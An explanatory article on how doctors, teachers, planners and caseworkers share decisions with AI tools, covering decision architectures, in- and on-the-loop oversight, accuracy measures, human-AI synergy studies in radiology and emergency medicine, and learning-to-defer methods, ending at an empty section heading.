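# How Experts and AI Share Decisions in Healthcare, Education, Planning and Other Public Services

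## What it means to share a decision with an AI

Doctors, teachers, planners and caseworkers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them make decisions. The software sorts cases, checks plans, drafts letters, simulates options or estimates risks. A trained professional, the *expert user*, is usually still responsible for the result. How much that person really decides depends on things such as what information the software receives, when its output appears, whether anyone has to look at it and who can undo the decision.

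For example, at a clinic in Nairobi, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer (a practitioner with a three-year diploma who sees patients on her own), examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. An AI tool then displayed a yellow box on her computer with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She could have ignored the advice and sent the child home.

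The box came from AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of Kenyan clinics, built into its electronic medical records. The tool uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever a clinician fills in one of a few important fields, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to another, the software sends the model everything in the notes so far. AI Consult then shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns, which the clinician may open or leave unread, or red, which opens a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before she can go on. She can accept, modify or disregard the advice, whatever the colour.

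A *decision architecture* is the arrangement that determines who sees a case and in what order, who advises, who decides and who can reverse the decision. Two tools can give similar advice and still have different architectures. The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button to ask for it. The second reviews every visit automatically, so the clinician no longer chooses whether to get a second opinion but still decides what to do with it. Timing is also part of the architecture. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them.

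### The four steps of a decision

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree.

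In her clinic, Njeri gathers the information by questioning and examining the patient. She and the model both analyse it, but she alone chooses what to do, and she acts by prescribing or referring. The model works only from the notes, so it cannot alert her to a symptom that nobody writes down.

Researchers often number the scale from 1, where the human has complete control, to 10, where the machine does. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) uses it to rate a tool for executive coaches that picks out unusual cues in a client's behaviour. The tool is at level 10 for gathering and analysing information, but at level 1 for choice and action, because the coach works out what a cue means and whether to ask another question. A cockpit alarm that calls "pull up!" is at level 4 for choice, because it suggests one action but doesn't carry it out. In schools, software often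 does the analysis and leaves the choice to teachers. It searches the data for students who need help, and teachers work out why they need it and what help to give. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds this pattern in many systems.

Designers have a reason to treat the third step, the choice, differently from the others. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) holds as a basic principle that automating the gathering, the analysis or the carrying out brings more benefit and fewer problems than automating the choice. But the steps are not fully separate, because whoever analyses the information also settles what the chooser sees, such as which options are on a shortlist. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human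 Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation already contains a series of intermediate decisions about which data matter and what follows from them.

### Five arrangements

Most systems in hospitals, schools, planning offices and welfare agencies follow one of five arrangements, or combine several.

In *triage*, an AI scores all cases, and the scores determine which ones humans examine and how closely. In *deferral*, the AI passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. A *second opinion* is AI advice that arrives after the expert has recorded a plan, as in Njeri's clinic. In *draft and approve*, the AI writes a message or document, and a human accepts, edits or rejects it before it takes effect. An AI can also generate options, or simulate the effects of each, for people to choose among. Finally, it can supply a *risk score*, a numerical estimate of how likely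 a person or case is to have a given bad outcome.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who has the last word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI routes cases | The AI, on every case | A human on the cases that reach one; the AI or a fixed rule on the rest | A benefits system passes applications with conflicting income records to a caseworker |
| The AI checks a plan | The expert user | The expert user | A clinical officer keeps or changes a diagnosis after an alert |
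| The AI drafts for approval | The AI | The expert user | A doctor edits a reply to a patient's message and sends it |
| The AI generates or simulates options | The people who set the goal and the limits | The planner or public body that chooses | A city weighs a park against shops or apartments on the same site |
| The AI supplies a risk score | The AI | The official | A police officer sees a reoffending score before deciding what happens to a suspect |

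A human makes the final decision in four of the rows. Routing is the exception, because a case that the AI clears may never reach a person who could catch an error. The column on who acts first is just as important. Njeri had a diagnosis in mind before the alert appeared, so she could compare the two. A doctor who opens a finished draft, or an officer who opens a file with "high risk" at the top, sees the AI's conclusion before forming their own. That order can encourage *automation bias*, accepting a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

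An *override* is a human's departure from the AI's recommendation. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) lists 20 types of decision authority. In ten of them a human decides and an AI contributes, and in the other ten the roles are reversed. A clerk who only enters the facts that a program uses to decide a case belongs to the second group, even if her name is on the decision letter.

### In, on and out of the loop

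Writers on automation often describe the human's position with a phrase about "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a result and acts. These phrases have no single agreed definition. *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) makes them more exact with five levels adapted from an earlier taxonomy.

- A human is *in the loop* when nothing takes effect until that person acts. The machine offers options for the human to choose from (level 1), or picks one and waits for approval (level 2).
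- A human is *on the loop* when the machine goes ahead unless the person stops it (level 3). Silence counts as consent here, whereas in the loop it counts as refusal.
- A human is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and reports afterwards (level 4), or acts and reports to nobody (level 5).

Level 4 is a borderline case. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) describes a system that acts by itself but reports its progress and lets a human intervene at any time. Many people would call that human "on the loop", but effective oversight depends on the report arriving while the person can still prevent the harm. If the report of a stopped benefit payment arrives a week after the rent was due, it is too late to prevent the harm, although an appeal may still repair some of the damage.

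One system can place its user in several positions at once. A triage tool may keep a radiologist in the loop for scans with high scores and out of it for the rest. The user's position can also depend on how the system is set up. Marking software puts a lecturer in the loop if students receive no grades until she approves them, and on the loop if grades go out on Friday unless she objects.

The phrases also leave out how much attention the human can give. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with a background in psychology or computer science to check the points that an AI had awarded to student answers. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which leaves less than 15 seconds per answer if they read them all. Such a person is formally in the loop, but *human oversight* in the fuller sense requires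 the powers, information, time and skill to monitor an AI, correct it and stop it. The EU's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk uses, and EDPS (2026) advises making it more formal and robust as the risk to people grows.

### What is particular to public services

In public services, the person who uses an AI tool is rarely the one who suffers from its mistakes, unlike a driver whose navigation system sends her down the wrong road. Penda's patients never saw the AI Consult screen, though those who joined a trial of the tool learned about it when they gave consent. People elsewhere may not know that software had any part in their case, and the EDPS warns of an imbalance of power between them and those who design, deploy or control the systems. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of a good service, because a caseworker can find a tool quick and pleasant even when it leads to unfair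 decisions about applicants she never meets.

Many officials also have legal *discretion*, which means the law lets them choose among several lawful decisions so that they can fit the decision to the person. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, gave its officers a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, but left the choice between custody and rehabilitation to the officers. Discretion allows officials to consider facts that rule-makers did not foresee, and a score built from past cases may not include them. An officer who always follows the score is no longer using the discretion that the law still grants.

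Officials who have discretion usually also have a duty to give reasons. A refused applicant needs to know which facts counted against her so that she can dispute them. An official who tells her only that "the system rated you high risk" gives her a category but no facts to dispute. The official therefore has to find the reasons in the case itself, or the software has to show the basis for its output in a form the official can check.

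People also often disagree about the goals of a decision. A specialist could examine the boy in Nairobi and establish whether he had a heart defect, but no specialist can establish whether a city should build a park, a commercial centre or apartments on a vacant site, an example that Van Rooy uses for AI-generated options. Even if a simulation predicts the traffic or the rents correctly, residents may disagree about what to build because they value quiet streets and cheap housing differently. Goals also affect how an algorithm's accuracy is measured. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. Before anyone can measure its accuracy, somebody has to choose between keeping grades comparable and judging each pupil on her own work.

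### Measuring whether it works

When a case has a right answer, a few measures describe how well a person or a machine finds it. In an invented example, 1,000 infants come to a clinic and 10 have a heart defect. An alert goes off for 9 of the 10, so its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it detects, is 90%. It does not go off for 891 of the 990 healthy infants, so its *specificity*, the share of healthy cases it does not flag, is also 90%. The alerts for the other 99 healthy infants are *false positives*.

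The clinic therefore receives 108 alerts, of which 9, or one in twelve, point to a defect. Most alerts are wrong because the condition is rare, even though both percentages looked good. A designer can require stronger signs before an alert fires, which reduces false positives but misses more sick children. Penda faced this choice when it set the limits between green, yellow and red. Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians may begin to ignore the alerts if the tool raises too many.

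Catching a problem does not always help the person who has it. A *process measure* records how the work was done, for example whether a doctor's notes contain an appropriate diagnosis. A *final outcome* is what happened to the person served, for example whether the child recovered. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult that used both. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the quality of notes, and interviewers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to check for treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death. The two kinds of measure overlapped slightly, because the definition of treatment failure also covered inappropriate prescriptions and missed diagnoses. Better notes may lead to better health, but the link is uncertain because patients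 can ignore good advice and many colds clear up whatever the doctor recommends.

Two further terms describe how well the expert and AI perform together. *Augmentation* means that the expert with AI does better than the expert alone. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than either the expert or the AI alone. If a doctor gets 80 cases in 100 right, an AI gets 90 and the two together get 85, there is augmentation but not synergy, and the pair gets five fewer cases right than the AI alone. If the pair got 93 right, there would be synergy. A study needs all three results to tell these situations apart. The AI Consult trial compared clinicians with and without the tool, so it could detect augmentation but not synergy.

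### Why randomised trials carry more weight

Njeri told reporters that on any other day she would have missed the boy's heart defect. She may well be right, but nobody can replay the visit without the AI's alert. Every claim that an AI helped depends on a comparison with what would have happened without it, and some study designs estimate that better than others.

A *before-and-after comparison* uses results from before a tool was introduced as the baseline. For example, a clinic that installs a tool in April might compare its error rate in June with the rate in February. But in between, the flu season may have ended, new staff may have arrived and managers may have started other reforms. Penda introduced an earlier set of computer reminders in 2019 and 2020 while also running other programmes to improve quality, so comparing the years before and after would measure the combined effect of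 all these changes, not the effect of the reminders alone.

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who works with the AI. Both groups go through the same season under the same managers, and with enough participants they will also resemble each other in ways nobody measured, such as motivation or talent. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians instead of patients, with 52 clinical officers working with AI Consult and 51 without it. If the tool had been switched on and off between visits, clinicians would have applied what they learned from its alerts to patients in the comparison group. However, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. The researchers therefore assumed that they needed one and a half times as many patients as a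 trial of unrelated individuals would. They also kept the interviewers who telephoned the patients unaware of which group each patient belonged to, so that expectations would not bias the answers.

The randomised trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from an expected 2% of patients to 1%. A trial of that size would probably not detect the benefit of a tool that prevented one failure in ten, even though such a tool would be worth having at a few cents a visit.

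## When an expert and an AI together do better than either alone

When a doctor and an AI give the same answer, the doctor usually has no reason to change it, so any gain from combining them has to come from the cases where they disagree. In an invented example, a doctor and an AI each check the same 1,000 X-rays for broken bones. Both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 70. Only the doctor is right on 80, and only the AI is right on 130. Working alone, the doctor gets 800 right and the AI gets 850.

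Now suppose the doctor records her own reading and then sees the AI's as a second opinion. Assume that answers on which they agree stand, so the 720 stay right and the 70 stay wrong. The result then depends on the 210 disagreements. Let *h* be the share of the 80 in which she keeps her own correct answer, and *a* the share of the 130 in which she accepts the AI's correct advice. The number the team gets right is:

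720 + 80*h* + 130*a*

If she sides with the AI in half of the disagreements, whoever is right, then *a* = *h* = 0.5 and the team gets 825 X-rays right. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone gets 850 right. If *a* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.5, there is synergy, because the team gets 851 right, one more than the AI alone.

The team beats the AI's 850 only if 80*h*, the number of AI mistakes the doctor corrects, is greater than 130(1 − *a*), the number of times she rejects correct advice. At *h* = 0.5 she corrects 40 mistakes, so she has to accept more than 69% of the AI's correct advice for the team to do better than the AI alone.

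The expert can't get the team past 850 right answers just by trusting the AI more. If she accepts the same share of its advice whether it is right or wrong, the team gets between 800 right, when she accepts none of it, and 850, when she accepts all of it. To pass 850, she has to accept good advice noticeably more often than bad. In the version with 851 right answers, she accepts 70% of the good advice and 50% of the bad.

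The formula treats all errors as equal, but a missed fracture may do more harm than an unnecessary cast, so the team with the most right answers is not always the safest. The assumption about agreed answers is also a simplification, because a doctor might have caught one of the 70 shared mistakes on a second look if the AI's agreement had not reassured her.

### When both make the same mistakes

The possible gain also depends on how often the doctor and the AI misread the same X-rays. In the table, the doctor always has 800 right answers and the AI 850, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

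| | Unrelated errors | The example above | The doctor shares all the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 720 | 800 |
| Only the doctor right | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 170 | 130 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 70 | 150 |
| Team with *a* = *h* = 0.5 | 825 | 825 | 825 |
| Team with *a* = 0.7, *h* = 0.5 | 859 | 851 | 835 |
| Best possible team | 970 | 930 | 850 |

A doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad gets 825 answers right, however much her errors overlap with the AI's. Being able to tell them apart helps most when the errors are unrelated. In the last column, the AI is right whenever the doctor is, so even with perfect judgement the team could only match the AI.

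Experts and AIs make some of the same errors. A blurred X-ray is hard for anyone to read, and an AI that learned from doctors' past diagnoses can also learn their mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about research, where human and machine judgements may agree because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

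Shared evidence also makes agreement look more convincing than it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of sick patients and wrongly flag 1% of healthy ones. Because the disease is rare, a patient with one flag has only a 6.5% chance of being sick. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%.

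But suppose the AI flagged the scan because of the same shadow that worried the doctor. In the extreme case, where the AI's flag merely repeats hers, the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as separate evidence will think it is 83.1% and may start a treatment that the patient probably doesn't need. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*.

A mathematical model treats the evidence about a case as a large pool of small clues. The expert sees some of them and the AI sees some. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the expert already has. The expert and the AI both estimate an unknown number, and the model scores them by their average squared error.

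The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, so it rises as someone sees more clues. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, τ_H the precision of the expert's clues and τ_A that of the AI's. The expected errors are:

- expert alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- expert with AI, under correlation neglect: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

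The term 1/T is the error the expert would have if the clues really were separate. The second term is the error added by overlap, because the AI brings less new information and the expert counts the shared information twice.

If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the expert already knows two thirds of the AI's clues, these formulas give the following errors.

| Precision of the AI | Expert alone | AI alone | Expert with AI | Smallest error |
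|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expert's | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | Expert alone |
| Equal to the expert's | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Expert with AI |
| 1.3 times the expert's | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.462 | AI alone |

The top row shows what the paper calls *impairment*, where the AI makes the expert worse. The middle row shows *complementarity*, the paper's word for synergy. The bottom row shows *automation*, where the AI still helps the expert, so there is augmentation, but the AI alone would do better than the two together.

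The overlap determines which of these regimes can occur. If the expert has fewer than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps her. If she has more than half, the AI helps only if τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). With the values in the table, synergy is impossible once the overlap passes three quarters. The best choice then switches directly from the expert alone to the AI alone when the AI becomes more precise than she is.

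Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone will eventually do better than an expert using AI. But an expert who knew exactly which clues overlapped would never do worse with the AI than either would alone. The model's case for automation therefore depends entirely on one human mistake, misjudging the overlap, which training or a better display might reduce. A display could separate the evidence that is new to the doctor from the evidence she has already entered. Amin and colleagues also recommend training AI to predict what experts miss. They don't measure the overlap in real workplaces, leaving that to later research, so nobody can yet use the model to tell which regime a given clinic is in.

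### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It covers 370 results from 106 early experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

Results are given as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, so that tasks with different scoring can be compared. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy on average.

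The average combines very different results for two kinds of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (g = 0.19), but that estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and is compatible with no gain. The difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the complete decision, and the human then chose between the two answers.

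Relative skill mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection illustrates this well because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, this is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the terms of the X-ray example, both their *a* and their *h* are high.

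These results are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments predate most work with modern language models, and many used crowdworkers or students instead of professionals. The results also varied so widely that the average predicts little about any one hospital or school. The loss may have been fading within the collection itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

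The design of the experiments may understate how well people can work with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study lasted one session, had no practice round and never told participants which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.30), but that estimate is based on only 24 results and is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

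None of those studies compared feedback with no feedback in a single experiment, so something else about them could explain the difference. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because people can hardly learn when to trust an AI without finding out when it was wrong. Many public services also lack this feedback. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened to the patient, and a caseworker who refuses an application may never learn whether the family was entitled to the money.

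The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The confidence interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown, but it has persisted with more capable AI.

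The new analysis also found better results for both augmentation and synergy when people and AI did different parts of the task. The 2024 collection had only three experiments of that kind, too few to settle the question. The new finding is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, and the analysis recommends experiments to test it.

Two weaknesses limit the conclusions that the new figures can support. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, include a measurement of the AI alone, so the finding on synergy rests on a small and perhaps unusual part of the literature. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

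### Radiologists and a better-informed machine

Crowdworkers who judge hotel reviews have little at stake and no training, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested professional radiologists. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions, on average, did not.

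The researchers trace this to two errors in how radiologists revised their judgments. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which means they rejected good advice (a low *a* in the formula above). They also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen for themselves, which is correlation neglect. The expert in Amin and colleagues' model makes only the second error, giving the AI's clues their full weight but counting some of them twice.

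Agarwal and colleagues last revised *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025. In an earlier abstract, they stated the main result more mildly, writing that AI predictions do not "always" improve performance. In both versions, they conclude that unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, the best design gives each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help.

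Radiologists may give an AI's findings more weight as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

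The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning its advice. The acceptance rate can't show which, because accepting more advice both raises *a* and lowers *h*. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The unchanged mortality is reassuring about safety, but the hospitals phased the tool in without randomising patients, and deaths are too coarse a measure to detect many diagnostic errors.

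### When the AI alone is stronger

In April 2026, researchers at Harvard and its partner hospitals published a direct comparison of doctors and AI, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). They took the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and gave the text to two experienced internal medicine doctors and to o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024. The model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay.

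Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of patients whose list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
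| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The advantage was largest on arrival, when the record contained the least information, and it was statistically significant only at the first two points. A preprint of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported similar figures for 79 cases. The title and abstract in *Science* no longer contain the word "superhuman".

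Nobody in the emergency experiment worked with o1, so these percentages do not show how well a doctor would do with its help. The most a doctor could add is also unknown. When patients arrived, o1 was right about 51 of the 76 and Doctor 1 about 42. Doctor 1 may have been right about all 25 patients o1 got wrong, or none, so the best possible team could get anywhere from 51 to all 76 right.

Older results that Brodeur and colleagues use for comparison suggest that access to an AI that outperforms doctors does not necessarily help them match it. On six written diagnostic cases, GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, had a median score of 92% alone. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, only slightly above the 74% for doctors with only conventional resources.

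On five other cases, about treatment decisions, GPT-4 scored 42%, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41% and doctors without it scored 34%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield takes this as a sign that doctors may defer to the AI without thinking for themselves. He may be right, but similar average scores are weak evidence of copying, since two people can both score 41% with quite different answers. In the diagnostic cases, the doctors clearly did not copy GPT-4 enough to match its score.

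### Should some decisions have no human?

If the doctor in the X-ray example follows the AI in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, the two of them get 25 fewer readings right in every 1,000 than the AI would alone. Reading the X-rays also takes up hours she could spend on patients whom no machine can help. On those assumptions, patients would do better if the hospital left the reading to the AI.

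In a 2025 editorial, Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the radiologist experiment, argued that radiologists and AI should have separate roles instead of both working on the same image. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). He does not think AI can take over all the routine work yet. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he says that point will come when systems can manage the range of tasks a senior trainee doctor handles. Some services already use AI for narrower tasks, and Fortune (2026) reports that an AI system in Utah prescribes medicine to patients.

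A common reply is that the human knows things the machine does not. The radiologist experiment supports this, because only contextual information helped. The emergency study used only text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see how ill a patient looks and hear how he breathes. This is the low-overlap situation in which Amin and colleagues' model favours working together. But it is a better argument for having people examine patients than for giving them the final say, because if a nurse writes down that the patient is grey and sweating, the AI can use that too. Human judgement remains valuable when important facts are never recorded, or when nobody thinks to record them until they turn out to matter.

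Critics also object that the tests don't resemble real work closely enough. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey notes in the Science Media Centre collection that the emergency study tested second opinions about diagnoses, not real-time decisions or patient management. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs care first, where to send a patient and what to do at once, and that they can make these decisions before they know the diagnosis.

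All 76 patients came from one leading hospital, and Xing points out that the study doesn't break down the AI's errors by patient group. The errors might be spread evenly or fall mostly on elderly patients or people who speak little English. This matters for a public service because average accuracy can improve while a particular group gets worse treatment. Average accuracy can also hide the most dangerous errors. In another of the paper's experiments, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

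Evidence from patients could settle some of this, but there is little of it. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials. The shortage weakens both sides of the argument, because people who want to keep a doctor in every decision also need evidence that the doctor prevents more harm than she causes. Accuracy tests on old records cannot show this.

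The objection about accountability is different because better accuracy would not resolve it. Someone would still have to answer to the patient when a diagnosis is wrong. Ash Hopkins and a colleague named Cornelisse wrote a commentary for *Science* on the emergency study. In ICT&health's *Medical AI races ahead of safety, experts warn*, they argue that medicine depends on judgement, accountability and professional oversight.

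That person need not have looked at every case. Hospitals are already responsible for laboratory machines whose results no doctor checks one by one. A patient or benefit claimant needs an institution that accepts responsibility, gives reasons and can reopen the decision. A doctor whose name is on a result she had no realistic chance of checking takes the blame for errors she could not prevent. The argument is harder to answer where the law gives an official discretion, or where people disagree about the goal, as with the vacant site in the first section. In those cases the public is owed a judgement about what matters, and an accuracy score cannot show that a machine has made the right one.

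For decisions that have a right answer, a hospital or agency can use its own records to test whether to automate them. It needs to know how often the expert and the AI are each right when they disagree, separately for each group of people it serves, and how often the expert using the AI chooses correctly between their two answers. Overall accuracy rates for the expert and the AI don't provide this information. The case for automation may also differ between easy and difficult cases, so a service might automate some and send the rest to a human, provided it has a reliable rule for telling them apart.

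## AI that decides which cases need a human and how many

One way to decide which cases an AI can settle alone is to compare its *expected loss* with a human's. The expected loss is the sum of each possible mistake's cost multiplied by its probability. The AI should defer to the human when its expected loss is higher than the human's plus the cost of the human's time.

Suppose an AI estimates the probability *p* that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, shows cancer. A missed cancer costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F* and a reading by a radiologist costs *R*. If the AI clears the woman, the expected loss is *pM*. If it calls her back for more tests, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Without a human, the AI should take whichever is smaller. The radiologist makes mistakes too. If her sensitivity is *s* and her specificity is *t*, the image should go to her when:

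min[*pM*, (1 − *p*)*F*] > *p*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*F* + *R*

In an invented example, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, a missed cancer as 100 and a reading by the radiologist as 0.05. The radiologist detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy women. The table shows the expected loss of each choice for three women.

| Probability of cancer | AI clears her | AI calls her back | Radiologist reads the image | Best choice |
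|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11 | AI clears her |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Radiologist reads the image |
| 10% | 10.00 | 0.90 | 2.10 | AI calls her back |

With these numbers, a radiologist should read the images for which the AI estimates a probability of cancer between about 0.13% and 4.3%. Above that range, her reading would do more harm than good, because she would wrongly send home one in five of the women who have cancer. This assumes that she doesn't know the AI's estimate, since knowing it might make her look harder. If radiologists become scarcer and a reading costs 0.10, the range narrows to between 0.19% and 4.1%.

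Somebody has to decide how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, which means an extra appointment and may also discourage women from returning for screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a US analysis in which 77% of women returned for screening after a correct all-clear, but only 61% returned after a false alarm that led to short-interval follow-up.

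### Learning when to defer

A case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for a human, so the simpler rule of sending a case to a human whenever the AI is unsure can make results worse. This happens if, for example, the AI is 60% sure of a diagnosis and doctors get only 55% of such cases right. The rule can also miss cases where a human would help, such as when the AI is 90% sure but doctors get 98% right.

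Research on *learning to defer* trains software on past human decisions as well as on the correct answers. Madras and colleagues introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Mozannar and Sontag showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that, if all errors count equally and the expert's time is not counted, the best rule is for the AI to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right about that case.

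One training method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. For each past case, the model earns credit for choosing the correct diagnosis and also for choosing "defer" if the expert was right. This provably leads to the best rule when data is unlimited and the model is fully flexible.

Training the AI and the deferral rule together can also change what the AI becomes good at. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, an expert classifies the majority group perfectly, while a simple model fitted to both the majority and the minority does badly on both. If the model can leave the majority to the expert, it can specialise in the minority. Their tests on chest X-rays used simulated experts, so they don't show how well the method works with real radiologists.

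Later work brings the method closer to a real workplace. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) adds a penalty for consulting the expert, which can represent the reading cost *R*. A rule that fits one doctor may not fit her colleagues, so *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) extends the method to a population of experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) deals with experts who have supplied only a few example decisions. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines the human's and the AI's judgements into one set of plausible answers instead of choosing who decides.

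The best-known medical version is CoDoC, which can be added to an existing diagnostic AI. It learns when to rely on the AI and when to defer to a clinician, using the AI's confidence scores, clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses from past cases. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed it with Google Research, reports that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms. The company describes the settings as hypothetical, and the results did not affect any patient's care.

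### Five ways to add AI to breast screening

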